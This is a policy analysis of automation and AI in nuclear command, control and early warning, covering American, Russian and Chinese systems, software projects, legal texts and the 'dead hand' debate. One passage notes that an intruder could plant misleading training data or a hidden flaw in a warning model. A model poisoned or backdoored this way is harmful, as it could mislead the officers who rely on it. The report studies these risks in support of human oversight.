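In Chinese military writing, "command automation" mostly means computerized communications, and the phrase long predates today's artificial intelligence. In a 1985 missile test, the Second Artillery tried out a microcomputer that could handle Chinese characters, using it to relay the commander's spoken instructions. By about 1998 all of its units had a network that sends orders, combines intelligence and monitors launches as they happen. Distant commanders can watch the preparations by live video. People still give the orders, and nothing Cunningham describes requires machine learning.

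There is much less published evidence on artificial intelligence. In 2019 Kania, a researcher on Chinese military technology, examined how the PLA was starting to explore AI, or might later use it, for early warning, decision support and targeting. This shows that the PLA was interested then, but not that it fielded anything. No public evidence shows that Chinese nuclear command uses a machine-learning model today.

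Foreign analysts have reason to expect China to use some software in this process, because early warning counterstrike leaves so little time. In the 7,000 km case, software that cut the assessment from two minutes to one would give leaders eight minutes to decide instead of seven. This expectation is based on incentives, though, and China's preference for strict control makes it unlikely that its leaders would let a machine order a launch. Xi also agreed with President Biden in 2024 that people should keep control of that decision. The same preference for control could still lead China to use software in the surrounding steps. Xi has removed most of his generals, and he might welcome a network that shows him the warning data directly and transmits his order without going through the officers in between.

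## Which functions are automated and where software is being added

Computers detect missiles and calculate their paths with little human help, while people judge what a launch means and give the orders. This division dates back decades, well before recent advances in artificial intelligence. Most of the software the United States is now developing falls between these two kinds of work, either sorting warning data before officers see them or preparing options for a president.

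### Automation, autonomy and artificial intelligence

An automated function is a step that a machine completes without a person acting. Autonomy is a machine's freedom to choose its own actions in circumstances its designers did not specify. A Russian silo missile that launches when it receives a valid signal from a command rocket is fully automated but has almost no autonomy, because it can do only one thing.

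Artificial intelligence (AI) is a looser term for many kinds of software that do tasks people associate with intelligence. For a warning system, a more useful distinction is whether programmers wrote the rules or a training procedure derived them from examples.

A programmer might write a rule that rejects any track still moving slower than 1 km per second two minutes after detection. An engineer can read that rule, look for missiles it would wrongly reject and change the number. To build a learned model, engineers instead collect thousands of old tracks and label each one real or false. A training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. One of the simplest models calculates

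P(real) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)),

where each x is a measured feature, such as speed or brightness, each w is the weight for that feature, and b is a constant. With two features, an engineer can still draw the line between "real" and "false" on a graph. With dozens of features and thousands of weights, nobody can see directly where the line runs.

Like a fixed rule, a trained model of this kind always gives the same answer for the same track. Generative models, which write text or produce images, can vary their answers and can produce false statements that sound confident. Public discussions of AI in nuclear command often fail to distinguish between fixed rules, trained models and generative models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* states that early-warning sensors already use "simpler forms of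 AI," but gives no example. Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026) calls the detection and tracking technology "semi-automated." Either description could fit the decades-old practice of filtering out bright spots that do not move like rockets.

### Three questions about any step

A machine's output shows how much of the work it is doing. When a radar computer gives an object's position and speed, the officer still has to work out what the object is, whereas a program that labels the object "hostile missile" automates part of that judgment.

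A process has a human in the loop if a person must act before the next step can begin. If the process continues unless somebody stops it, engineers call this a human on the loop, and how useful that person is depends heavily on how long they have to object.

A person's ability to check a machine also depends on having information that did not come from it. An officer at NORAD who telephones a radar site may learn that a technician is running a test. Without such a source, the officer could notice an absurd result, such as a missile moving backward, but not a plausible error. The Federation of American Scientists warns that automation bias, the habit of deferring to a machine, can reduce the formal decision-maker to an observer.

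The table applies these questions to the American system. The entries draw on the procedures that earlier sections describe, some of which date from 2011 or before.

| Step | What the machine outputs | Must a person act before the next step? | Does that person have independent information? | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Bright spots or radar echoes above a threshold | No | Does not apply | Automatic |
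| Tracking | A path with position and speed | No | Does not apply | Automatic |
| Impact prediction | A likely impact area and time | Not for the calculation, but the site crew checks the event before reporting it | Some, from test signals and knowledge of faults | Automatic |
| Correlation | Combined reports with duplicates removed | Yes | Yes, from intelligence and calls to the sensor sites | Machine-proposed, human-confirmed |
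| Attack assessment | Displays of missiles and threatened areas | Yes, the responsible commander | Yes, from intelligence and other officers | Human |
| Planning | Possible strikes with estimates of damage, resources and time | Yes, planners and lawyers | Some, from intelligence and experience | Machine-proposed, human-confirmed |
| Conferencing | Secure connections | Yes, war room staff | Yes, people on the call can question one another | Human |
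| Message routing | Copies of the order on several links | Yes, to release the order, but probably not at every relay | Little is public | Automatic after release (inferred) |
| Authentication | Codes generated in advance | Yes | Yes, a sealed card in the crew's own safe | Human |
| Launch | The weapon's status, then the launch sequence | Yes, several people | Very little beyond the message | Human, then automatic |

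Technical difficulty only partly explains which functions are automated. People still authenticate the launch order, even though a computer could compare two codes faster and more reliably than a tired crew. Predicting where a warhead will land requires much harder calculations, and computers have done it since the first missile-warning radars.

The word "human" also covers people with very different information and power. A launch crew can refuse to act but has little basis for judging the order, while the NORAD commander has much better information but no power over the weapons.

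Public evidence supports only a partial table for Russia and China.

| Step | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Automatic, including a grade for the size of the alarm | Probably automatic, since alerts reportedly reach a command center within three to four minutes |
| Impact prediction | Automatic, with results shown to senior officers | No firm evidence |
| Attack assessment | Human, though a large alarm may reach the General Staff before officers have evaluated it | No firm evidence |
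| Conferencing | Human | No firm evidence |
| Message routing | Automatic once command rockets are in flight | People give orders, and a computerized network carries them |
| Launch | Human for most forces, but automatic for silo missiles that receive a command rocket's signal | Human, as far as outsiders know |

Russia differs from the American pattern in two ways. It forwards large alarms early, and its silo missiles respond to Perimeter, the backup system. Neither function requires a machine-learning model.

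### FORGE and the false-track software

The largest American change to warning software is Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution (FORGE), the ground system that processes data from infrared warning satellites. According to Sodders's *Sense, Make Sense, Win*, an article from the Space Force's acquisition command, FORGE is meant to gather and combine data from old and new satellites and get the results to military users quickly. Space Operations Command announced that the warning squadron at Buckley had accepted FORGE's second delivery, which includes mission data processing, on September 23, 2025. This part of FORGE is therefore in use.

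*Firefly's SciTec Strengthens Space Force Missile Warning With New GEO Sensor Data* (Griffith, 2026) reported in October that SciTec had added infrared data from geosynchronous satellites to FORGE under a $259 million contract. The software that controls the satellites is further behind. The Space Force broke the long-troubled program into smaller pieces in 2023, and Breaking Defense's *Space Force FORGEing ahead with missile warning ground system* (2025) gave 2028 as the forecast for a fully working command-and-control system. Combining data from several satellites does not in itself require machine learning, and it is unclear from public information whether FORGE uses any.

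A separate Northrop Grumman project does use machine learning. Called False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning, it is for the ground stations of SBIRS, the current warning satellites, and is easy to confuse with FORGE because of its timing and purpose. In January 2024 the defense news outlet C4ISRNET reported that Northrop was training the software on real-world data to recognize features such as speed, shape and altitude. Sodders, in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, puts the project's budget at $5.4 million, including $3 million from an internal Space Force competition.

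In a proof-of-concept study on more than 100,000 recorded tracks, both real and false, the method removed 80 percent of the false ones and did not discard any real event. The software has received funding, and the Space Force planned to accept it for operations by the second quarter of fiscal 2025, which ended in March 2025. There appears to have been no public announcement that it did, so the software's use in the live warning system is unconfirmed.

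Sodders also gives figures for the problem it addresses. Space Force personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. If both figures describe the same set of tracks, only about five events a month are real, which is hard to reconcile with the six to 20 missiles Hayes reports in one uneventful shift at Buckley. If all 6,500 events were real, there would be 7.8 million false alarms a month, or three every second, far too many for people to examine. The two figures probably come from different stages of the processing, so they can't be used to work out how many false alarms an operator sees.

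Cutting false tracks by 80 percent would still leave 240 for every real event, down from 1,200. Operators would have far fewer tracks to examine, but the chance that a randomly chosen one was real would rise only from about 0.08 percent to 0.4 percent.

Accounts also differ on what operators would see. Sodders writes that the software should reduce how many false events reach them. John Stengel, a Northrop director, told C4ISRNET that the system would flag an object that did not seem to be a real missile but still show it to an operator, who would decide. Perhaps the software removes only the clearest false tracks and flags the doubtful ones. The difference affects safety because operators can correct a wrong label but would not see a track that was wrongly removed.

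### Combining warning data

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, wants software to handle more of attack assessment. DIU's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* invited companies to submit proposals by September 24, 2026. The software would combine satellite images, radar data, live video and classified intelligence reports, and would have to display results within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two.

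The solicitation does not mention nuclear command, and *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) describes the project in terms of missile defense. Agahi discusses it as a possible aid to nuclear warning. The same sensors serve both missions, so the software could affect nuclear warning even if DIU did not intend this. But using it for nuclear warning would be a later decision, and no contract award is public.

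DIU wants the software to detect and classify events and attribute them to particular actors. "Who launched it?" is one of the four questions in an attack assessment, and a commander currently answers it with help from intelligence staff. The software's alerts would carry confidence scores and could support an analyst who must approve each one, a person who only supervises, or an automated process with no person in it. DIU also wants a direct data link that can drive automated command-and-control systems. Whether an officer stays in charge of this step could therefore depend on how the users at each installation configure the software.

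Five seconds would be a small delay in an assessment that takes two minutes or more. The larger saving would come from combining the evidence before the officer starts work. However, an officer who had spent those minutes comparing satellite and radar reports would know where they disagreed. DIU tries to preserve some of that knowledge by requiring the software to show its reasoning and the source of its data.

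### Planning, routing and maintenance

Strategic Command wants AI mainly for tasks that support the decision to use nuclear weapons. In October 2024 General Cotton, then its commander, said that it was developing "AI-enabled human-led decision support tools." According to TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025), Cotton later said that if a president asked for something new, Cotton would rather promise options in "a couple of minutes" than in a couple of hours. He also wanted AI to help process intelligence and track the status of the forces. He denied that the command had or would ever have a machine like the one that controls the missiles in the film *WarGames*.

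Cutting planning from hours to minutes would save staff time and could also let planners prepare a new option during an attack. In the slow ICBM case, with five minutes left to decide, a plan that took two minutes could be ready in time. But planners and lawyers examine prepared options over months, and nobody could examine a new one as carefully in the remaining three minutes. The forces would also need time to receive and load any new targeting data.

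At a conference in 2025, Major General Ty Neuman, then in charge of plans at Air Force Global Strike Command, proposed a different use: having AI choose the fastest and most secure path for a message from the president to the forces. He said that a human operator could not work out which of many paths an enemy had compromised. Yet he also wanted a human in the loop, because AI output is only as good as its data. That person would apparently have to confirm a route without being able to tell whether it was a good one.

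A simpler safeguard for short messages is to keep sending them over every link at once. With the three links in the earlier example, software that chose only one would have to choose correctly more than 97 percent of the time to do better. It would be safer to use the software to suggest extra paths or find faults than to choose which links to leave out.

Colonel Ryan Rose of Space Systems Command, speaking at the same event, suggested using AI to predict when equipment will need maintenance and to identify trends in cybersecurity data. Intrusion detection software usually learns the pattern of normal network traffic and flags departures from it. Agahi describes a similar use for sensors, where software flags unusual readings that indicate a fault. Such software might have helped in June 1980, when a faulty chip produced false missile counts, though a simple fixed check on the messages could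 also have caught that error.

The danger of these uses depends on what the software can do after raising an alarm, though they seem less dangerous because none of them identifies an attack or selects a target. A maintenance program that recommends replacing a part gives a technician time to check. An intrusion-detection program that automatically disconnects a suspicious computer could cut off a command post during a crisis.

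| Project | What the software would do | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FORGE data processing | Process and combine infrared data | Fielded in September 2025 |
| FORGE command and control | Control warning satellites | Funded, with completion forecast for 2028 |
| False-track reduction | Separate missiles from false tracks with a learned model | Funded and tested on recorded data, with fielding unconfirmed |
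| Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine | Combine data and score possible threats | Proposals sought, with no award announced |
| Strategic Command decision aids | Help to prepare options and summarize information | In development in 2024, with present stage not public |
| AI for message routing | Choose paths for messages to the forces | Proposed |
| AI for maintenance and network security | Predict faults and detect intrusions | Proposed for nuclear command |

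### Too few attacks to learn from

Nobody has ever fired a nuclear missile at another country from across an ocean, so engineers have no records of such an attack to train a model on. They can use test launches, space launches and conventional missile wars instead. From these, a model can learn to distinguish a rocket from a fire, but not a nuclear attack from a large exercise, because none of the recorded launches was a nuclear attack.

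DIU lists the ability to use synthetic data (simulated examples) as an advantage for bidders. Simulation can produce thousands of attacks, but all of them reflect what the designers expect an enemy to do. A model might learn that attacks begin with a salvo from Russian silos because the simulator always started them that way. It would then do badly against an enemy with a different plan, even though it did very well on further simulations.

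Much of the real data on a foreign missile comes from that country's own tests, so an enemy partly controls the examples a model learns from. It could hide an unusual flight path until a war. Stengel said that Northrop would have to add new foreign weapons to the software's training, which would help only after the United States had observed them. The Federation of American Scientists also warns that an intruder could plant misleading data or a hidden flaw in the model.

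### Proving that a rare error is rare

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of the software. With 1,200 false tracks for each real one, a program that labeled every track false would be right 99.9 percent of the time but miss every missile. Testers need separate counts of the real missiles the software misses and the false tracks it labels as real.

The false-track study reported no missed missiles, but the strength of that result depends on how many real missiles were in the data. If the 100,000 tracks had the same ratio as Sodders's operational figures, only about 83 were real. If the software misses a fraction m of all missiles, the chance that it would catch all 83 is (1 − m)⁸³, which is 5 percent when m is about 0.035. So a perfect score on 83 missiles would be compatible with missing as many as one in 28. With 10,000 real missiles, the same calculation would give about one in 3,300. Both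 calculations assume that future missiles will resemble those in the study.

False warnings of a major attack are rarer still, so testing takes far longer. To show with the same 95 percent confidence that a system produces no more than one such warning every ten years on average, testers would need about 30 years of operation without one, and the satellites would have changed by then. Engineers can replay old data much faster than real time, but replaying the same quiet decade thousands of times is no substitute for testing on data from many independent decades.

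### Old equipment and fixed certificates

New software also has to work with old equipment. Space Systems Command's *USSF reinforces resilience of National missile warning architecture* announced that modern mobile ground stations were replacing systems from the 1960s. Until 2019, the Air Force used eight-inch floppy disks in a computer network that carries messages to nuclear forces. Old computers often lack the memory and processing power to run a large model, so engineers may have to put the model on a separate computer and connect the two. That connection can fail or give an intruder a way in.

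Old systems have some advantages. Many are isolated from other networks, and their operators have had decades to discover their faults. Traditional certification suits systems that rarely change, because testers check a fixed version of the hardware and software against a list of requirements and must do further tests after any later change.

A learned model fits that process badly. The false-track software examines dozens of features for each track. Even with only 24 features and ten test values for each, there would be 10²⁴ combinations, too many to test. Fixed-rule programs can also have too many combinations to test, but engineers can read the rules and focus their tests on the boundaries between them.

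Retraining adds to the difficulty because each new version may need to be certified again, but a model that is never retrained will gradually fall behind new missiles and sensors. DIU favors products that can automate deployment, monitoring and retraining, which suits commercial software better than a warning system whose approved version is frozen. One compromise is to retrain the model on a separate computer, run it beside the approved version for several months without showing operators its results, and replace the old version only after a review. This is slower, and during those months the warning system would use a model that engineers already knew was out of date.

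Secrecy also makes testing harder. DIU expects companies to demonstrate their products in an unclassified setting, but testers of Strategic Command's planning software have found that they cannot fully check it without real, classified data. A product that does well in a demonstration may therefore not perform as well in the real system. The Federation of American Scientists recommends testing the software together with its operators, including when they are tired, distracted or under pressure.

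### A model that only ranks alerts

Suppose the Space Force adds a model that only sorts alerts, putting the most likely missiles at the top of the list. One night a crew receives 40 alerts in five minutes, one of which is a real missile, and has time to examine 12. The figures are invented.

Without the model, the crew examines alerts in no useful order and has a 30 percent chance of reaching the missile. The model ranks a familiar type of missile in the top 12 alerts 95 percent of the time. But it gives low scores to a new type and ranks it in the top 12 only 10 percent of the time, so the crew would be more likely to reach that missile without the ranking.

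If one missile in a hundred is of the new type, the model's average success rate is still 94 percent. An evaluation that reported only the average would not reveal the problem. An enemy planning a surprise attack would have good reason to use the new type.

The scores can also mislead the crew in the other direction. Suppose engineers trained the model on equal numbers of real and false tracks, and it gives an alert a 94 percent chance of being real. In the training data, the features of that alert were about 16 times as common among real tracks as among false ones. In operation there are 1,200 false tracks for every real one, so the odds that the alert is real are 16 to 1,200, or about 1.3 percent. Engineers can correct the score for the higher share of false tracks in operation, but an officer who sees "94 percent" on the screen has no way to know whether they did.

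Formally, the crew in this example still decides which alerts to report, and the NORAD commander still decides whether there is an attack. But the crew never sees 28 of the alerts, so the ranking helps determine what evidence the commander receives. If the commander telephones the site to check, the crew will honestly reply that it has found no missile.

Radar could still reveal the error, because it would detect an ICBM's warhead about ten minutes after launch regardless of the satellite model's output. The mistake would delay the warning by most of that time but would not hide the attack completely. Dual phenomenology would offer less protection if the same model also ranked the radar tracks, since one error could then lower the ranking of both reports.

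Time pressure makes such checks harder to keep, as conventional war has shown. According to Agahi, American forces used AI to find possible targets in Iran in 2026, which greatly shortened the targeting process. Agahi also reports that a strike on February 28 hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people. Public evidence does not settle how much the software contributed, but reviewers who save time by accepting a list of targets have less chance to find errors in the intelligence behind it.

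Designers can give the crew some information that is independent of the software's ranking. They could display every alert on a map beside the ranked list, or ask an operator to judge the raw sensor data before seeing the score. A second crew could also examine a random sample of the low-ranked alerts. A 5 percent sample would reveal a repeated error within weeks or months, but it would have only a one in 20 chance of catching any particular missile that the software had ranked low.

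## Which steps are kept for people, and why

The United States and China have both promised that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. That promise sets no limit on using software to sift the evidence beforehand or machines to carry out the order afterward. A 2022 American policy covers all of these steps, but the law and the agreement with China that followed are narrower.

### What the official texts cover

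The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, as the Congressional Research Service quotes it, commits the United States to keeping a person involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or stop nuclear use. This covers the warnings and advice that reach the president as well as the launch itself.

What the promise covers depends largely on the word "critical." Computers already detect and track missiles without anyone acting, so either those steps are not critical or a later check by the site crew is enough. A program that deleted doubtful tracks before a crew saw them might keep the promise on the first reading but break it on the second.

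In section 1638 of the defense act for fiscal 2025, Congress set a policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards." The safeguards it lists are the functioning of the weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the need for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision. None of them concerns the warning data. The word "should" makes the section a policy rather than a prohibition, so AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* overstates it by including it among laws and agreements that prohibit fully autonomous nuclear decisions.

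At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, President Biden and President Xi affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, cites the agreement as evidence of a growing consensus that AI must not replace human judgment in authorizing or executing a launch. Even read that broadly, the agreement does not cover the information leaders use to make the decision. Neither government can inspect the other's software, so each has to rely on the other's assurance.

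| Text | Information behind the decision | Decision to use weapons | Carrying out the order | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 posture review | Covered if "critical" | Left to the president | Covered if "critical" | Policy, which a president can change |
| Section 1638 | Not covered | Left to the president | Covered | Policy statement in law |
| Biden–Xi statement | Not covered | Covered | Unclear | Political promise |
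| Senate committee's bill for fiscal 2027 | Not covered | Covered | Unclear | Binding if enacted |

### What has changed since 2024

The Trump administration has not issued a replacement for the 2022 posture review. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators in March 2026 that the declaratory policy of Trump's first term was "very good," according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*. Declaratory policy is what a government says about when it might use nuclear weapons, so his remark does not show whether the administration will keep the promise about human control.

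The rules for military AI have changed more. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) reports that it rescinds and replaces Biden's memorandum on AI in national security, and describes a shift from caution to rapid adoption. A framework issued under Biden's memorandum had barred agencies from using AI to remove people from the same "informing and executing" steps. That ban is now in force only if a later order has restated it. The new memorandum also tells the Pentagon to update its policy on autonomous weapons, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. Section 1638 remains in force because a president cannot repeal a law by memorandum.

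Congress may now go further. The Senate Armed Services Committee's defense bill for fiscal 2027 would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon," according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee did not adopt a ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the committee's text with the version the full House had passed, so the prohibition was not yet law.

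### The proposal for an American dead hand

*America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) makes the best-known argument against keeping people in the decision. It proposes that the president choose responses in advance. Software would then detect an attack, select one of the approved responses and order the strike. This system would act on its own assessment of the incoming weapons, whereas Russia's Perimeter waits for nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership.

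Lowther and McGiffin also list three alternatives to AI: forces that could better survive a first strike, a policy of striking first when intelligence indicates an attack is coming, and missiles close enough to an enemy to give it equally little time to respond. They concede that AI is "no panacea." After heavy criticism, Lowther (2019) stressed in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* that AI had been only one of four options. But the two returned to the AI option in March 2024 in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks.

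A country might want an automated launch system because it would have little warning of an attack, or because the attack could kill its leaders. Either reason could be enough, but the system would also have to work reliably, and enemies would have to believe it was switched on.

### Too little time to decide

Lowther and McGiffin write that a president may have at most six minutes to decide, and that hypersonic and stealthy cruise missiles will shorten that time. They quote a RAND engineer who said a hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch.

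O'Brien (2019) replies in *Whither Skynet?* that the new Russian weapons change less than this suggests. On a long flight, a hypersonic glider is slower than an ordinary ICBM warhead, so it gives leaders more time, although they may not know where it will land. Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo can threaten ports but not Strategic Command's headquarters, far inland in Nebraska. Submarines with cruise missiles could already threaten Washington during the Cold War.

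Automation would also do little against low-flying cruise missiles. It can shorten the time between detection and launch, but these missiles largely evade the warning sensors.

Speed matters less if some of the forces can wait. Acton describes the problem as two unknowns: whether the attack is real, and whether the president responds at once. Let p be the probability that it is real, G the value of the retaliation that waiting would lose, and L the harm of launching at a country that had not attacked. An immediate launch makes sense only if p × G is greater than (1 − p) × L, which means

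p > L / (L + G).

If L is ten times G, the president should be at least 91 percent sure that the attack is real before launching. In the earlier example, two independent alarms on a quiet day gave only 50 percent. Submarines at sea raise the required confidence because much of the retaliation would survive a delay. If they could deliver nine-tenths of the retaliation that would otherwise be lost by waiting, G would fall to a tenth of its earlier value and the president would need to be 99 percent sure.

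Lowther and McGiffin could answer that submarines may become easier to find, or that an enemy might cut their communication links. Both risks are good reasons to protect the submarines and those links, but neither makes a false alarm less likely.

### If the leaders are dead

An enemy might try to escape retaliation by killing the president. The Institute for Law & AI calls the president's sole authority a potential single point of failure, at least until officers work out who is next in command. It suggests that a government worried about assassination by drones could give more people launch authority, and it calls a dead hand a more extreme measure.

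The law of succession already provides a replacement for the president, and because submarines can wait for weeks, officers have time to find that person. Giving commanders launch authority in advance, as in the Cold War, would avoid the search. This increases the risk of an unauthorized launch, but a commander can still notice that a reported attack makes no sense. O'Brien also suggests cheaper measures, such as letters of last resort on submarines and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in flight.

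A machine would also depend on communications. It would have to send a valid order to the same submarines and silos, so an attack that cut off a successor could cut off the machine too. The Soviet Union built rockets to carry the order for this reason. An American system would need something similar, which a surviving officer could use just as well as a machine could.

The case for automation is stronger for a country with less warning of an attack and fewer forces that can hide. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* includes the argument that Russia needs an automated chain of command and the United States does not. That argument supports using automation to make sure an order gets through, but it does not justify letting software decide whether an attack is real.

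### Whether a machine would make fewer mistakes

Lowther points out that people are prone to stress, groupthink and bias, and that critics expect perfection from AI but not from people. He writes that the United States has avoided nuclear mistakes through layers of security, and that an AI system would need them too.

Layers of checking help only if they fail for different reasons. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov doubted the Soviet alarm because it showed so few missiles and because, according to War on the Rocks, the early-warning radars had not detected them. The first reason relied on his knowledge of what a real attack would look like, which the satellite computers lacked. Several programs reading the same sensor data could all make the same error.

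Automatic systems in other fields have failed in this way. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) cites the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software contributed to fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019 by pushing the nose down when a faulty sensor indicated that it was too high. The paper also cites the 2010 "flash crash," when automated trading erased about a trillion dollars of stock value within minutes. The market recovered, but nobody could reverse a missile launch.

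O'Brien adds that a crisis would be the worst time to rely on sensor data, because an enemy would feed the sensors misleading information beforehand and attack satellites and communication links once fighting began. The program Lowther and McGiffin mention, which mastered the board game Go, did not face this problem because a Go player can always see where the pieces are.

Even a very low error rate adds up over decades. NORAD had about two false alarms a year in the late 1970s. If an automatic system rejected 999 out of every 1,000 alarms like these and launched on the other one, the chance of a mistaken launch would be about 0.2 percent a year, or nearly 10 percent over 50 years. Perimeter reduces this risk because leaders activate it only in a crisis, but a system meant to respond to a surprise attack would have to stay on all the time.

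Support for automatic launch is rare even among people who favor a strong nuclear force. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, a commentary from the conservative Heritage Foundation, Peters (2026) concludes that the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions probably outweigh the benefits. Peters would still use AI to study how a conflict might escalate.

### Whether an enemy would believe it

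An enemy may doubt that a leader would really start or continue a nuclear war. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining, compared a nuclear standoff to a game of chicken, in which a driver can win by visibly throwing away the steering wheel. An automatic launch system would have a similar effect, because a computer would launch even if doing so were suicidal.

In their August 2026 article *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz warn that an aggressor could exploit this. They draw on three experiments about an imagined Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In each, President Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO attacks his forces there with missiles or strike aircraft. People control the launch in one version, while in the other an AI system launches automatically when it detects a NATO attack. Participants also read that British and American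 intelligence agencies had confirmed the threat was in place.

| | British public, September 2023 | British public, February 2024 | Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Versions each person read | One | One | Both, in random order |
| Effect of automation on the perceived chance that Russia would carry out its threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | None (about 39% either way) |
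| Effect on support for defying the threat | Lower | No significant effect | About 9 points lower |
| Effect on the perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | More than 13 points higher | Higher | No significant effect |

In the first experiment, 20 percent of participants strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9 percent for the other version. For the second, Schwartz and Horowitz removed a sentence saying that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision, which made the two versions more alike. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier draft, also reports that both explicit threats were more credible than an ambiguous one.

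Automation made the threats more credible to the public but not to the members of Parliament, who are closest to the people who would decide. The members of Parliament still became less willing to defy Putin. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their own estimates, or thought an automated threat would make it easier to explain backing down to voters. The August article's summary leaves out the difference between the two groups, stating only that automation made the threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down.

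These experiments offer only limited support for an American dead hand. In their scenario, the nuclear threat protects an invasion, and people have good reason to doubt that a leader would start a nuclear war over Estonia. A threat to retaliate after a nuclear attack is already much easier to believe, so automation would add less credibility. A real enemy would also not be assured, as participants were, that the system was on. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend such systems, and a summary by the Royal Australian Air Force lists bans on nuclear automation among their proposals.

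Automation makes a threat more credible by making it harder to stop, but this also makes errors more dangerous. Take the 0.2 percent yearly chance of a mistaken launch, and suppose such a launch would be as bad as a deliberate attack. If the chance of a deliberate attack were 0.1 percent a year, the machine would add more risk than it removed even if it deterred every attack. If that chance were 1 percent, the machine would have to prevent at least a fifth of attacks to offset the risk it added. Nobody knows the real figures, but a country with a secure means of retaliation has little room for such a large improvement in deterrence.

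### When software filters the evidence

A state that rejects a dead hand still has to decide how much software may do before a person decides. A president could choose freely but base the choice on information a program had selected. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), it is unclear what human control means if leaders rely on AI-generated assessments, or if events move so quickly that they have no alternative.

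In 2024, General Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said that AI must never make nuclear decisions but called for research on its "indirect integration" into them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*. In a July speech, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball warned that speed could weaken human oversight of war plans as well as decisions.

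Accounts differ on how far the US military has adopted AI for nuclear operations. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, write that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although work on cybersecurity for nuclear command continues. Kimball quotes the current head of Strategic Command as saying in March that AI and machine learning are "now integral" to its mission and help it interpret large streams of data. Both accounts could be right, because a tool that the Pentagon buys for general intelligence work can shape a nuclear warning without anyone counting it as nuclear AI.

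Keeping software out of the analysis of evidence altogether would have drawbacks. O'Brien gives the example of the *Aleksandrovsk*, a Soviet cargo ship. American intelligence photographed it in 1962 at a base where the Soviet Union stored nuclear warheads, and later photographed it unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the photographs until January 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. During the crisis, American commanders had planned to bomb and invade the island. Software that matched the photographs in time could have warned them that nuclear warheads might already be there.

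That example suggests that letting software bring neglected evidence to analysts, but not hide evidence from them, would be more useful than a ban. An analyst who is shown extra evidence still has the rest and can reject a bad match, but cannot do so when the software hides evidence. Some errors are also more dangerous than others. If a program wrongly casts doubt on a real attack, the president may lose some of the ICBMs, but submarines could still retaliate. If it wrongly makes a false alarm look convincing, it could help start a war. Designers could therefore demand much stronger proof from a program that can raise an alarm than from one that can only cast doubt on alarms, provided that officers still see every alarm it casts doubt on.

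Scharre and Depp call China's 2024 agreement a valuable first step and say that much work remains. Extending it to cover how programs filter the evidence would be difficult. Two governments can agree that a person must give the order without revealing how their warning systems work, but a rule about filtering would require them to say which programs they use and what those programs remove.

### What a fail-safe review checks

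A fail-safe review is an independent, comprehensive check of whether nuclear weapons and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, mistaken or unauthorized use. Congress ordered one in section 1644 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2022, and the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review endorsed it. The fail-safe review was to examine the safety, security and reliability of the weapons, the command system and the network that produces attack assessments, with particular attention to cyber risks.

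The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, wants every nuclear-armed country to carry out such reviews periodically and to cover AI in them. It argues that AI may invalidate three assumptions behind earlier reviews. The table lists these assumptions, along with checks suggested by the problems of learned models and short decision times.

| Earlier assumption | How AI could undermine it | What reviewers could check |
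|---|---|---|
| Systems behave largely as designed | A model's behavior depends on its training data and can change with retraining | Which version is in use, who can change it, and what errors it has made |
| Human judgment remains central | Officers may see only what software selects, or have no time to question it | Whether officers have other sources of information and use them in exercises |
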